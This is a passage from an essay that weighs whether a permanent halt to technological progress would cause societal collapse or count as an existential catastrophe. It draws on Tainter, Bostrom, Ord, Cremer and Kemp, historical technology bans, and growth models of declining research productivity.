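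Suleyman's figure for minerals looks less alarming in context. The World Bank's *Minerals for Climate Action* (2020) also expected production of lithium, cobalt and graphite to rise by nearly 500 per cent, but by 2050 rather than his 2030. Much of that demand is for batteries and other clean technology, so it results partly from efforts to solve the climate problem. Batteries don't burn their metals, so recyclers can recover them, and manufacturers already mass-produce lithium batteries without cobalt.

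A society that keeps using a finite resource, though, will eventually run out of it. In 1974 Solow found that a society with fixed technology could keep its consumption constant forever while an essential resource dwindled, but only if its population stayed constant, its machines never wore out, and capital could replace the resource almost without limit. Real machines wear out, and more sawmills can't make up for a lack of trees. To last thousands of years without new technology, a society would therefore have to live on sunlight, recycled materials and crops grown without exhausting the soil.

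Medicine might be the clearest case of MacAskill's tiring climber. Bacteria keep evolving, so existing antibiotics gradually stop working. A large international study published in *The Lancet* in 2024 estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and forecast 1.91 million in 2050 if present trends continue. Crop pests and plant diseases similarly adapt to farmers' defences. Without new drugs and new varieties of wheat, a society's technology would get less effective even if nobody forgot anything. Better hygiene and more careful prescribing could slow the spread of resistant bacteria. The forecast is a long way from a collapse, since more than 60 million people die each year from all causes, but it runs only to 2050, and bacteria will keep evolving after that.

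### Tainter's diminishing returns

Suleyman and Bhaskar's appeal to history depends on an explanation of why societies collapse. The best-known explanation is in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) by the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter. According to Roman (2023) in *Theories and Models*, Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity includes specialized occupations, social classes and central control by officials.

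Tainter thinks societies become complex because complexity solves problems. If harvests fail, a ruler might appoint officials to organize irrigation and store grain. The first efforts bring large benefits and take few resources. Later ones take more resources and achieve less, and people still have to maintain the earlier ones. Eventually a society uses most of its surplus to maintain itself and has little left to deal with an invasion or a drought. Some of its members may then decide they would be better off without it.

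The Roman Empire is his main example. Conquest paid for itself at first, because the Romans seized the treasure their neighbours had saved up. After the expansion ended, they had to pay for defending and governing a huge territory out of each year's harvest. Emperors put less and less silver in the coins, and later raised taxes so high that some peasants abandoned their land. By the fifth century the western empire could no longer pay for its defence.

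This does seem to support Suleyman's argument. A new source of energy or a better tool can give a society more resources for dealing with its problems. A society with frozen technology would have to meet every new difficulty with more officials, rules or work, and so it would reach the point of poor returns sooner. Tainter, however, believes that research has diminishing returns too. If so, continued invention also postpones the trouble, but doing so takes more and more resources.

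Tainter's theory also leaves room for survival. In later work he describes how the Byzantine Empire deliberately became simpler after losing much of its territory and revenue in the seventh century. It cut soldiers' pay and gave them land to live on, and it survived for another eight centuries without a great invention to rescue it. Tainter also defines collapse as a loss of complexity, which is not always a catastrophe in the sense the dilemma intends. A peasant who no longer has to pay a ruinous tax may be better off. That would be little comfort today, because billions of people get their food through complicated systems of trade and transport.

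The historical record can't show whether stagnation causes collapse, because it contains so few societies that invented quickly. The economist Frey writes in *How Progress Ends* that stagnation was the norm for most of human history. The Christian Science Monitor's *Technological Creativity* calls technologically creative societies unusual, and says the West has lifted most of its people above subsistence only in the last two centuries. Tainter calls collapse "a recurrent feature of human societies". So nearly all societies invented slowly, including both those that collapsed and those that lasted. To show that stagnation causes collapse, we would have to compare them with enough inventive societies over many centuries, and we don't have that record yet.

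### Economies designed not to grow

Some economists deny that a modern society needs growth. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), Herman Daly, who later worked at the World Bank, described an economy in which the population and the quantity of physical goods stay roughly constant. People in it use materials and energy no faster than nature can supply them and absorb the waste. Daly proposed that governments limit the extraction of resources and auction the rights to it. He also wanted minimum and maximum incomes, because the poor could not rely on growth to make them better off.

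Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, goes further in *Less Is More* (2020) and argues for degrowth, a planned reduction in the energy and materials that rich countries use. Wasteful production would close down, while public services, a shorter working week and a fairer distribution of income would protect what people need. He distinguishes this from a recession, in which an economy that depends on growth stops growing and people lose their jobs. Degrowth would instead share out the remaining work.

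Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated in 2024 that a decent standard of living for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of the energy and materials the world now uses. If that is even roughly right, hard physical limits would not make a society that stopped inventing collapse. It is unclear whether voters in rich countries would accept such a cut in consumption, and so far none have chosen it. Critics of degrowth also doubt that a government could shrink an economy this much without causing the unemployment and bankruptcies of an ordinary recession.

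These replies challenge the first step of Suleyman's argument, that living standards depend on growth. Auerbach similarly rejects the idea that technology forces societies to pursue ever higher productivity. But none of these arguments defends a technological standstill. Daly and Hickel show how a society might live without growth, but they don't try to show that it could live without invention. Daly wanted knowledge and technology to keep improving while the physical economy stayed the same size, and Hickel welcomes more efficient technology and better renewable energy.

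### Costly, unstable or fatal

A standstill would certainly do harm. Living standards in the most technologically advanced countries would eventually stop rising, people would die of diseases that further research could have cured, and every ageing country would face harder choices.

Whether a society that stopped inventing would be unstable depends on when and how it stopped. A sudden halt in a world full of debts and pension promises would be much more dangerous than one that governments had prepared for over decades. A halt would also be more dangerous if it began before the world had built enough clean energy. Even a well-prepared society would slowly weaken as bacteria became resistant to existing antibiotics and people used up the best mineral deposits. It might last for a century on present technology, but I doubt that it could last for thousands of years.

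Suleyman and Bhaskar don't establish that a society that stops inventing would collapse. Their argument also assumes that people would fail to adapt as things slowly got worse. The political evidence gives some reason to fear this, but the same failure would be dangerous in a society that kept inventing. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* warns of a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that anything we can imagine technology doing is almost within reach. Even when a problem can't be solved without new technology, that technology might not arrive in time.

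A society could make a standstill safer by exempting the research it most needed, such as work on antibiotics, crops and clean energy. But the exemptions for antibiotics and crops would keep biology laboratories open and preserve much of the knowledge that Suleyman fears somebody will use to make a pathogen.

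## Whether a lasting standstill would itself be a catastrophe

Suppose people permanently stop developing technology but can still sustain themselves on sunlight and recycled metal, keep diseases in check, and give their children a decent life for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Bostrom would still call this an existential catastrophe, the same term he uses for human extinction.

### Permanent stagnation

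In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorts these risks into four classes based on what he calls technological maturity, a state in which a civilization has close to the highest feasible levels of productivity and control over nature.

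- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

A lasting standstill is a plateau, which belongs in the second class along with collapses that are never reversed or keep recurring. Bostrom thinks a plateau would be an enormous loss because mature technology could produce far more good from the same matter and energy, and spacecraft would bring much more of both within reach.

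In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The philosopher Hilary Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent in her paper *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is only the easiest to grasp of the ways to lose this potential. He also discusses "desired dystopias", bad futures that people choose because they don't see what is wrong with them. One of his examples is a world that renounces all further technological progress. This sense of "dystopia" is much wider than Suleyman's, since nobody in such a world need be watched or coerced.

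### How much the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

1. The future that humanity could achieve is vastly better or larger than the present.
2. Losing that future permanently would be a loss comparable to extinction.
3. A permanent standstill would lose it.

Bostrom's 2013 paper gives three estimates of how many people could live in the future. The lowest assumes that a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for another billion years. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. The second assumes that humans settle other star systems, and the third assumes that most future minds run on computers. The last column of the table shows how much of each estimate a standstill would reach if it supported a billion people for a billion years.

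| Future | Years of life | Lives of a century | Share achieved by a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | All of it |
| Humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² | One part in 10¹⁶ |
| Minds on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | One part in 10³⁶ |

Bostrom uses his lowest estimate of the number of future lives to show that extinction would be an immense loss even if nobody ever left the Earth. But a world with frozen technology could still reach that number, so the estimate gives no reason to call a standstill a catastrophe. The number of lives given up makes a standstill almost as bad as extinction only if one of the larger estimates is roughly right. Those estimates depend on people settling other star systems or on computer minds having experiences, and nobody knows whether either is possible.

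Bostrom can reply that even a small chance of people spreading across the universe is enough for his argument. If there is a 1 per cent chance that 10³² people will live across the universe, the expected number is 10³⁰, a hundred trillion times as many as a standstill on Earth would support.

This reply can justify accepting almost certain extinction. Suppose we must choose between a guaranteed standstill with 10¹⁶ good lives and continued development, which leads either to immediate extinction or to 10³² good lives. If we simply maximize the expected number of lives, we should choose development whenever its chance of success is better than one in 10¹⁶, even if the chance of extinction is 99.9999 per cent.

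Philosophers call this willingness to let tiny chances of huge gains decide everything "fanaticism". Some defend it, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, existential risk researchers who criticize how their field developed, say in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that they know of no practical and consistent answer to the problem.

The first premise could instead rest on quality of life. Perhaps mature technology would give people five hundred healthy years, and a standstill would deny this to everyone. This argument doesn't depend on how many future people there would be, but it makes the second premise harder to accept. Someone who dies at eighty after a happy life has missed a great deal if five hundred years were possible, but we wouldn't normally say that this was nearly as bad as dying in infancy.

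### People who are never born

Many people deny that a missing life is a loss, because someone who never exists can't be deprived of anything. Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it says, roughly, that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On such a view, a sudden extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people. A standstill would kill nobody in that way, and the 10³² people who never lived would not count as a loss. Greaves notes that it isn't clear what these views imply even about extinction. If everyone chose to have no children, it would be hard to identify anyone who was harmed.

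Defenders of Bostrom's view might answer that people born in a frozen world will have worse lives than they could have had. But Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large changes of policy affect who meets whom and when they have children. So after a few generations, a world that kept inventing would contain entirely different people from a world that stopped. No one in the frozen world would then be worse off, because none of them would otherwise have existed.

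Some philosophers take this as a reason to compare the lives in one future with the lives in the other, even if different people live them. A standstill could then count as a loss, but the loss would be the difference between good lives and better ones, which is much smaller than the difference between good lives and none.

Another version of the objection to a standstill concerns only people alive now. Under a standstill, all of them will die, but some might not if research continued and cured ageing. The press article *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'* reports that Bostrom recently made a similar argument. He suggested that a small chance of AI killing everyone might be worth accepting, because advanced AI might free humanity from "its universal death sentence".

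If somebody expects forty more years of life in a standstill, and development offers an even chance of a thousand years or immediate death, then development gives the longer expected life, at five hundred years. Many people would still refuse that gamble, and they could reasonably object to somebody else taking it for them and their children. The calculation also depends on a cure for ageing arriving in time for people who are already alive, which is much more specific than the claim that humanity would eventually reach technological maturity.

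### Whose potential?

Cremer and Kemp object to Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. They think it assumes one ideal of the future, in which humans become something more than human and use as much of the universe as they can. They point out that the definition counts both extinction by nuclear war and a billion fair, sustainable years without major technological progress as existential catastrophes, and doubt that most people would rank the two together.

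Ord's definition doesn't mention technology, but Cremer and Kemp think this only hides the problem, because nobody can say what would destroy humanity's potential until somebody says what that potential is. They point out that Ord describes it largely in terms of space travel and the transformation of human beings. Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then take its time to decide what it wants, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't make themselves safe without first knowing what counts as a safe future, and therefore what they value.

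Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the ideal. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. Total utilitarians, the consequentialists who want to maximize the sum of well-being, must be fewer still. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view can still be true, but they argue that it is risky to let a small group decide, according to its own values, which dangers everybody should accept.

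A permanent standstill would be a serious loss by ordinary values, though this does not show that it would be comparable to extinction. Someone who thinks it would be a catastrophe could point out that parents who would like a cure for their child's cancer already want technology to advance, whether or not they care about spaceships. Humanity also has not finished working out what it values, and Bostrom argues that this is a reason to leave future people with the power to act on whatever they learn.

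Cremer and Kemp are less convincing when they question why a future without industry would be so terrible for people who value virtue, freedom or equality. Before modern medicine and sanitation, nearly half of all people died in childhood, which matters to parents whether or not they are utilitarians. Their case for a billion sustainable years is stronger for a standstill, which would keep the vaccines and water pipes the world already has.

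Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom as saying that, because of how he defines existential risk, a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster. Since this follows from his definition, calling a standstill an existential catastrophe adds no further argument against it. The case against a standstill depends on whether we should care about the outcomes his definition covers.

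### A million good years

The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* makes a similar complaint about MacAskill. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strongest versions, the most important one. According to the article, longtermists would judge a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years to be as bad as a nuclear war. This isn't a fair summary of MacAskill, who mainly worries that stagnation would leave humanity stuck with problems it couldn't solve.

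The complaint should be stronger when applied to Bostrom. He told UnHerd that many collapses might not be existential catastrophes, because civilizations have risen and fallen before. So a nuclear war that killed half of humanity wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, but the peaceful paradise would be, and in his terms the war could be the better outcome.

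In a more modest standstill, eight billion people would live good lives for a million years. If each person lived for a century, that would be 80 trillion lives, nearly 700 times the number of people born so far. They could fall in love, raise children, write music and reform their governments. Yet this total is so small compared with the larger estimates in the table that, on those estimates, the standstill looks almost as bad as extinction.

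Bostrom's supporters can appeal to another argument of Parfit's. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end human history. If extinction is so bad because of the future it destroys, it seems inconsistent to ignore a future lost to a standstill.

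But a standstill wouldn't lose everything that extinction would. Parfit reasoned that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that extinction would end the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. A world with frozen technology could still have those years, the arts, moral progress and much of pure science. By Parfit's reasoning, extinction is much worse than a standstill, at least if we leave out other star systems and computer minds.

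Two outcomes can also both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad. If the term covers any loss of most of humanity's expected future, it covers a loss of 95 per cent as well as a total loss. On Bostrom's own lowest estimate, a billion-year standstill would allow 10¹⁶ more lives than extinction. To pass the fourth test for a third option, a standstill only has to be better than the dilemma's two outcomes, and the lost-potential argument doesn't rule that out. The argument does count against choosing a standstill while there is still a fair chance of a much better future.

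### Standstills that can end

Bostrom's definition requires the loss of potential to be permanent, and Greaves notes that Ord intends the same. A civilization that stopped inventing for a thousand years and then resumed would not have lost its potential. Bostrom's original definition, from 2002, says "permanently and drastically". CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University that studies ideas of the apocalypse, therefore goes too far when it reads that definition as covering any social or political tendency that holds back humanity's progress towards a technological utopia.

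On Bostrom's values, a permanent standstill looks terrible because the future could hold so much value, but a temporary one would lose very little of it. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Existential risk* gives his conclusion that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He argues in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years would waste less than 1 per cent of what they offer.

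The harm done by a delay also depends on what eventually ends human history. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* uses Ord's distinction between an end that comes on a fixed date and an end whose date depends on how humanity develops. If the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years, a thousand-year pause uses up a millionth of the time available. If humanity will instead destroy itself a century after some invention, a pause before the invention also postpones the end, so no time is lost overall. The essay argues for faster progress on the grounds that most of the value probably lies in futures with a fixed end. Even in those futures, the loss is small unless the pause is extremely long.

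It is harder to say what makes a standstill reversible. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. She thinks this should count as an existential catastrophe even though escape is possible. Similarly, a treaty that lets its members repeal it isn't reversible in any useful sense if they will almost certainly never be able to do so.

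So a halt can be more or less reversible, and the chance of its becoming permanent matters. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Suppose a temporary halt would cut that to one in twelve, but might become permanent. Even if we treat a permanent standstill as no better than extinction, the halt improves the odds as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 9 per cent. At 9 per cent, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 91 per cent of eleven in twelve, or about five in six, the same as without a halt. The one in twelve figure is invented, but the example shows that a small chance of permanence isn't enough to rule out a halt.

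Several things could make a halt permanent. The officials who enforce it might not want to give up their power, and a generation raised to fear invention might never reconsider. Researchers might also lose their skills. In the 2000s, American engineers took years to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because most of the people who knew how had left and the records were poor. Governments could guard against some of this by giving the halt an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it, and by having universities keep teaching the science. But having more trained scientists would also make it easier to cheat.

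A standstill chosen by free people is reversible in principle, because they can always change their minds. But they might keep choosing it forever, as in Ord's desired dystopia. Greaves rejects a definition of potential as what humanity could expect if it always acted for the best. Under that definition, a freely chosen standstill would never destroy any potential, because people could resume whenever they wanted. She rejects it because many of the futures that worry people, such as lasting tyranny, are bad precisely because humanity fails to act for the best. It still matters that each generation in the free society, unlike under the tyranny, would have a real chance to decide otherwise.

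### A permanent ban on advanced AI

Bostrom told IBTimes UK in 2015 that it would be a "great tragedy" if nobody ever developed human-level AI. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on a later interview with him, reports that this view is common among people who worry about existential risk.

Some longtermists argue that never building advanced AI would be a serious moral failure. Without it, they say, humanity couldn't settle other star systems, end scarcity or protect itself from every natural disaster. A civilization that banned advanced AI forever might survive another 100,000 years at roughly today's standard of living and then die out when an asteroid hit. They consider this almost as great a loss as going extinct now, compared with what was possible.

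This argument also assumes that people could never do these things without advanced AI. Its supporters mostly show that AI would be faster, doing in years what might otherwise take researchers millennia. But if it is worth waiting 10 million years to reduce risk by one percentage point, slowness is not a strong objection. And if Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is true, a ban on AI alone could only delay these things. A ban that did last might rule out minds on computers, which the largest estimate in the table depends on, but it wouldn't obviously stop biological humans from travelling to other stars.

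*Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* describes what people could achieve without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can. Its examples are cheap solar and nuclear energy, longer lives, space travel, genetic engineering, automation with existing AI and better ways of making political decisions. The essay claims that things could go well without AGI "at least for a while", not that they probably will. Its author hopes that a richer and wiser world would eventually build AGI safely, so the essay defends a long delay rather than a permanent ban.

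Several readers thought this too hopeful. One pointed out that testing a treatment for ageing means waiting decades to see whether people live longer. Another expected falling birth rates and biological dangers to be fatal to a world without advanced AI. If that reader is right, the ban would end in a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and one could object to it without appealing to lost potential.

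## How likely a worldwide standstill is

To bring about a standstill by choice, people have to hold back inventors who would profit from carrying on. Without that choice, technology stops advancing only if inventors run out of ideas, money or successors.

### Why rivals would carry on

People who doubt that the world could agree to stop usually point to competition. Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to go on developing a new weapon. A state that continues gains a lead if its rival stops, and avoids falling behind if its rival continues. So both continue, even though both might prefer that neither had the weapon. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies face a similar choice when they compete for market share.

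Signing a treaty doesn't remove the problem, because a state can gain most by signing and then cheating. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

But the argument assumes that continuing is good for whichever state does it. Suppose a state values a lead at 10 units and its own destruction at minus 1,000. If continuing after its rivals have stopped would raise the chance of its destruction by more than 1 percentage point, the state does better to stop too. Each state would then maintain a halt as long as it trusted the others to do the same, so a halt would be much easier to achieve than in a prisoner's dilemma.

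Governments would still have to agree about the risk. If twenty of them estimate it separately, some will underestimate it, and the most optimistic one may go ahead with the technology whatever the rest think. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

A halt to all technology is also harder to defend against the competition argument than a halt to one dangerous technology. A country that secretly developed a better battery or a cancer drug would gain from it without endangering itself, so fear of its own invention wouldn't deter it.

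### How long a ban would survive

Suppose 20 states or companies could each break a ban, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, whatever the others do. The probability that all 20 keep to the ban for a year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. At least one would probably break it within four years, and the chance of it lasting 50 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If only three could break it, the chance of it lasting 50 years would be 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent.

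So much depends on how many actors there are. For some technologies the number is small. Only a few companies can make the most advanced computer chips, and in many industries most innovation comes from a handful of cities that other countries find hard to imitate. A halt to all technology would involve far more than 20 actors, because any country with competent engineers could break it, in any industry.

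The calculation also assumes that the actors are independent, but monitoring and sanctions would link them, since a government that expects others to catch and punish it is less likely to cheat. If the other members detected and reversed nine breaches in ten, each actor's chance of ending the ban would fall to 0.1 per cent a year. A ban among twenty actors would then have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

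Uncertainty about how well the monitoring works can alone change the answer. Suppose it is equally likely to work well, giving each actor a 0.01 per cent chance of breaking the ban each year, or badly, giving each a 1.99 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, but the ban now has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, because it would very probably hold if the monitoring worked well and almost certainly fail if it worked badly. The 0.004 per cent figure comes from treating the risk from each actor in each year as independent.

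Nuclear weapons suggest that the links between countries' decisions can be strong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s; today nine do. Bomb material is hard to make, but alliances and inspections also held countries back, and each government that abstained gave its neighbours less reason to build a bomb. But a government that sees a rival break a ban has more reason to break it too.

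None of this helps much over very long periods. For 20 independent actors to have an even chance of keeping a ban for 1,000 years, each would need a less than one in 28,000 chance of breaking it in any given year. Treaties and sanctions could make the actors less independent here too, but the treaties would have to outlast the governments that signed them.

### Technologies that societies gave up

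People who think restraint is possible often mention guns in Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan had more guns than any other country by the end of the century, but then almost entirely went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns concentrated gun-making in a few places, required licences and gradually ordered fewer guns. Perrin thought this was possible partly because the islands were hard to invade and partly because the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

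Historians have since challenged this account. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), described how farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. The warrior class kept guns too, but had little use for them during more than two centuries of peace. So the Japanese kept their guns but stopped improving them when they had nobody to fight. After the American warships arrived in 1853, Japan quickly acquired modern rifles and artillery.

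China's Ming dynasty gave up sending great fleets overseas, which it had done better than anyone else. Between 1405 and 1433, its admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets as far as East Africa. The court then ended the voyages, which were expensive and which powerful officials opposed, and spent more on defending the northern border against the Mongols. Private merchants kept trading by sea, often illegally, before the court relaxed its restrictions in 1567. By then the Portuguese had been sailing to China for half a century.

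Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, collected more recent cases in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She argues that societies often decline to pursue technologies that look valuable, so competition can't be as irresistible as people claim. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about half a million people a year. A US rule largely stopped work on the vaccine from 1979 until regulators withdrew the rule in the mid-2000s.

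Nuclear power is another of her examples. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about a fifth since the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013, no American utility started building a reactor that it went on to finish. Stricter safety rules made reactors much more expensive, and high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand made them less attractive.

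| Case | Where | What stopped | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | One country | Most improvement of military guns | Reversed after 1853 |
| Ming voyages | One country | State fleets to distant oceans | Europeans took over many of the routes |
| Strep A vaccine | Mainly the United States | Most vaccine development | Reversed in the 2000s |
| New nuclear reactors | United States | Nearly all new building | Partly reversed, while other countries kept building |
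| Human cloning | Most of the world | Attempts to clone a person | Still holds, as far as anyone knows |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | Most of the world | Most outdoor experiments | Weakening, as small companies have begun to try it |

Four of the six were local or mainly local, and societies later wholly or partly reversed at least three of them. Cloning and geoengineering come closest to worldwide restraint, but they have been practical possibilities for only a few decades, and no country has yet gained an obvious advantage over its rivals by going ahead with either.

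These cases count against the simplest version of the competition argument. The United States let other countries overtake it in building reactors, and it didn't become a police state to do so. But each case concerns a single technology or a narrow group of them. American utilities burned coal and gas instead of building reactors, and engineers kept improving gas turbines and solar panels. People lose much less by giving up one technology when they can turn to others, and a general standstill would close off those alternatives as well.

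A deliberate halt to all technology looks very unlikely this century. It would require far more actors to hold back than any past ban did, and most industries would have much weaker reasons to do so. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people might change public opinion enough to make a halt possible, but the halt would then come after the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

### Research that buys less growth

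An unchosen standstill wouldn't require anyone to agree. The best-known evidence for one comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity stays the same, a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate. Economists tested this by dividing the growth of American productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) by an estimate of research effort. They estimated effort by dividing spending on research and similar work by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

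"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the extra researchers, who didn't speed up economic growth. The rest, a factor of less than two, reflects slower growth. At this rate research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

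National figures could be misleading, because growth might come from entirely new products even if old ones become harder to improve. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The productivity of research on crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 per cent of the sampled companies listed on the American stock market. Research on some cancers, however, became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before becoming less so.

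"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges that its title is slightly misleading. It counts an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, so a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A country that finds the same number of useful new gadgets each year may still be growing more slowly in percentage terms.

This matters a great deal for a standstill. In the version of the model that fits their evidence, growth depends on how advanced technology already is:

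growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

As in Solow's model, A is the level of technology; S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements become harder. For the whole economy, β is about 3. Suppose technology is now improving by 1 per cent a year and the number of researchers never changes. Progress then keeps slowing but never stops. After a century, the rate will have fallen to 0.25 per cent, and technology will be about 1.6 times as productive as today. After a thousand years, the rate will be 0.03 per cent, and technology will be about 3.1 times as productive as today.

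The number of researchers cannot keep doubling either. Doubling every 13 years for a century would multiply it by about 200. The world had nearly 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, by UNESCO's count, so that increase would require roughly half of today's workforce. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Aschenbrenner highlights another of Jones's calculations, that temporary changes account for 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s. These changes include longer schooling and a rising share of people doing research, neither of which can continue forever. At the remaining 0.3 per cent a year, incomes would take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 at the old rate.

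The long historical record gives some reason to doubt that a worldwide standstill is likely. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. Growth has usually sped up over the centuries, so people's improvement has generally been the stronger effect, and the slowdown of the last fifty years is the exception. But much of that acceleration happened while population growth was also speeding up, which is no longer the case.

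### The dispute over patents

A newer study challenges the idea that research itself is to blame. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents as a more direct measure of ideas. They found that over 45 years, American companies got more patents, on average, for a given amount of research. Companies whose patents grew faster still tended to increase their productivity faster, but the growth that remained after allowing for patents had declined.

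More patents could mean more trivial ones. According to Asterisk magazine, which described an earlier version of the study, the researchers also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Companies were getting about three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The Asterisk article attributes the slowdown to markets, where efficient companies now take customers from inefficient ones more slowly than they used to.

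Patents are an imperfect measure too. American courts made them easier to defend in the 1980s and later allowed more of them on software, so companies had reasons to patent ideas they would once have kept secret. But if Fort and colleagues are even partly right, a country might stop getting richer while its laboratories kept producing inventions, some of them dangerous.

Biotechnology can advance quickly even when economic growth is slow. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, and for most of that time productivity in rich countries grew unusually slowly. Slow growth would therefore have given the professor no reason to worry less about DNA synthesizers in garages.

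### A shrinking population

Even if research stays productive, there may be fewer people to do it. In most rich countries women have fewer than two children on average, which is too few to keep the population from eventually falling. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what would happen to growth if birth rates fell this low worldwide. He assumes that everyone has some chance of finding new ideas, so a smaller population finds fewer of them.

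In his simplest model, research productivity stays the same while the population falls by a fixed percentage each year. The growth rate then falls along with the population, and income per person approaches a ceiling:

final income = today's income × e^(g/η)

Here g is today's growth rate and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1 per cent a year, income levels off at about 2.7 times today's. If ideas also get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, it levels off at 1.6 to 1.9 times today's. In that case technology gets halfway to its ceiling in roughly 85 to 133 years.

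Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. It is the closest thing in these models to a true standstill, because new ideas stop coming. But the world isn't stable, because its population keeps shrinking. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, the population would fall from today's eight billion to about 54 million after 500 years. Jones also assumes that no knowledge is lost. If it were slowly lost, living standards would fall.

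Governments could try to raise birth rates, but in Jones's model they can act too late. Once the population has fallen far enough, an extra child adds so little to the stock of ideas that even the best policy can't restore lasting growth. Jones stresses that this is not a forecast. Groups that have large families might come to make up more of the population, people might stop dying of old age, or AI might take over finding ideas.

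### AI as a supply of researchers

The last possibility matters most at present. In these models, an AI system that does research counts as extra researchers, and people can build more computers even if they have fewer children. Doubling research effort once would make up for about 13 years of falling research productivity, and multiplying it by ten would make up for about 43. The amount of AI research would have to keep rising for growth to continue indefinitely, but growth would no longer depend on the number of people.

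How much this helps depends on what is causing the slowdown. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are correct, a large number of artificial researchers is just what the economy needs. If the obstacle lies in markets, more inventions would help less, because companies would still struggle to turn them into growth.

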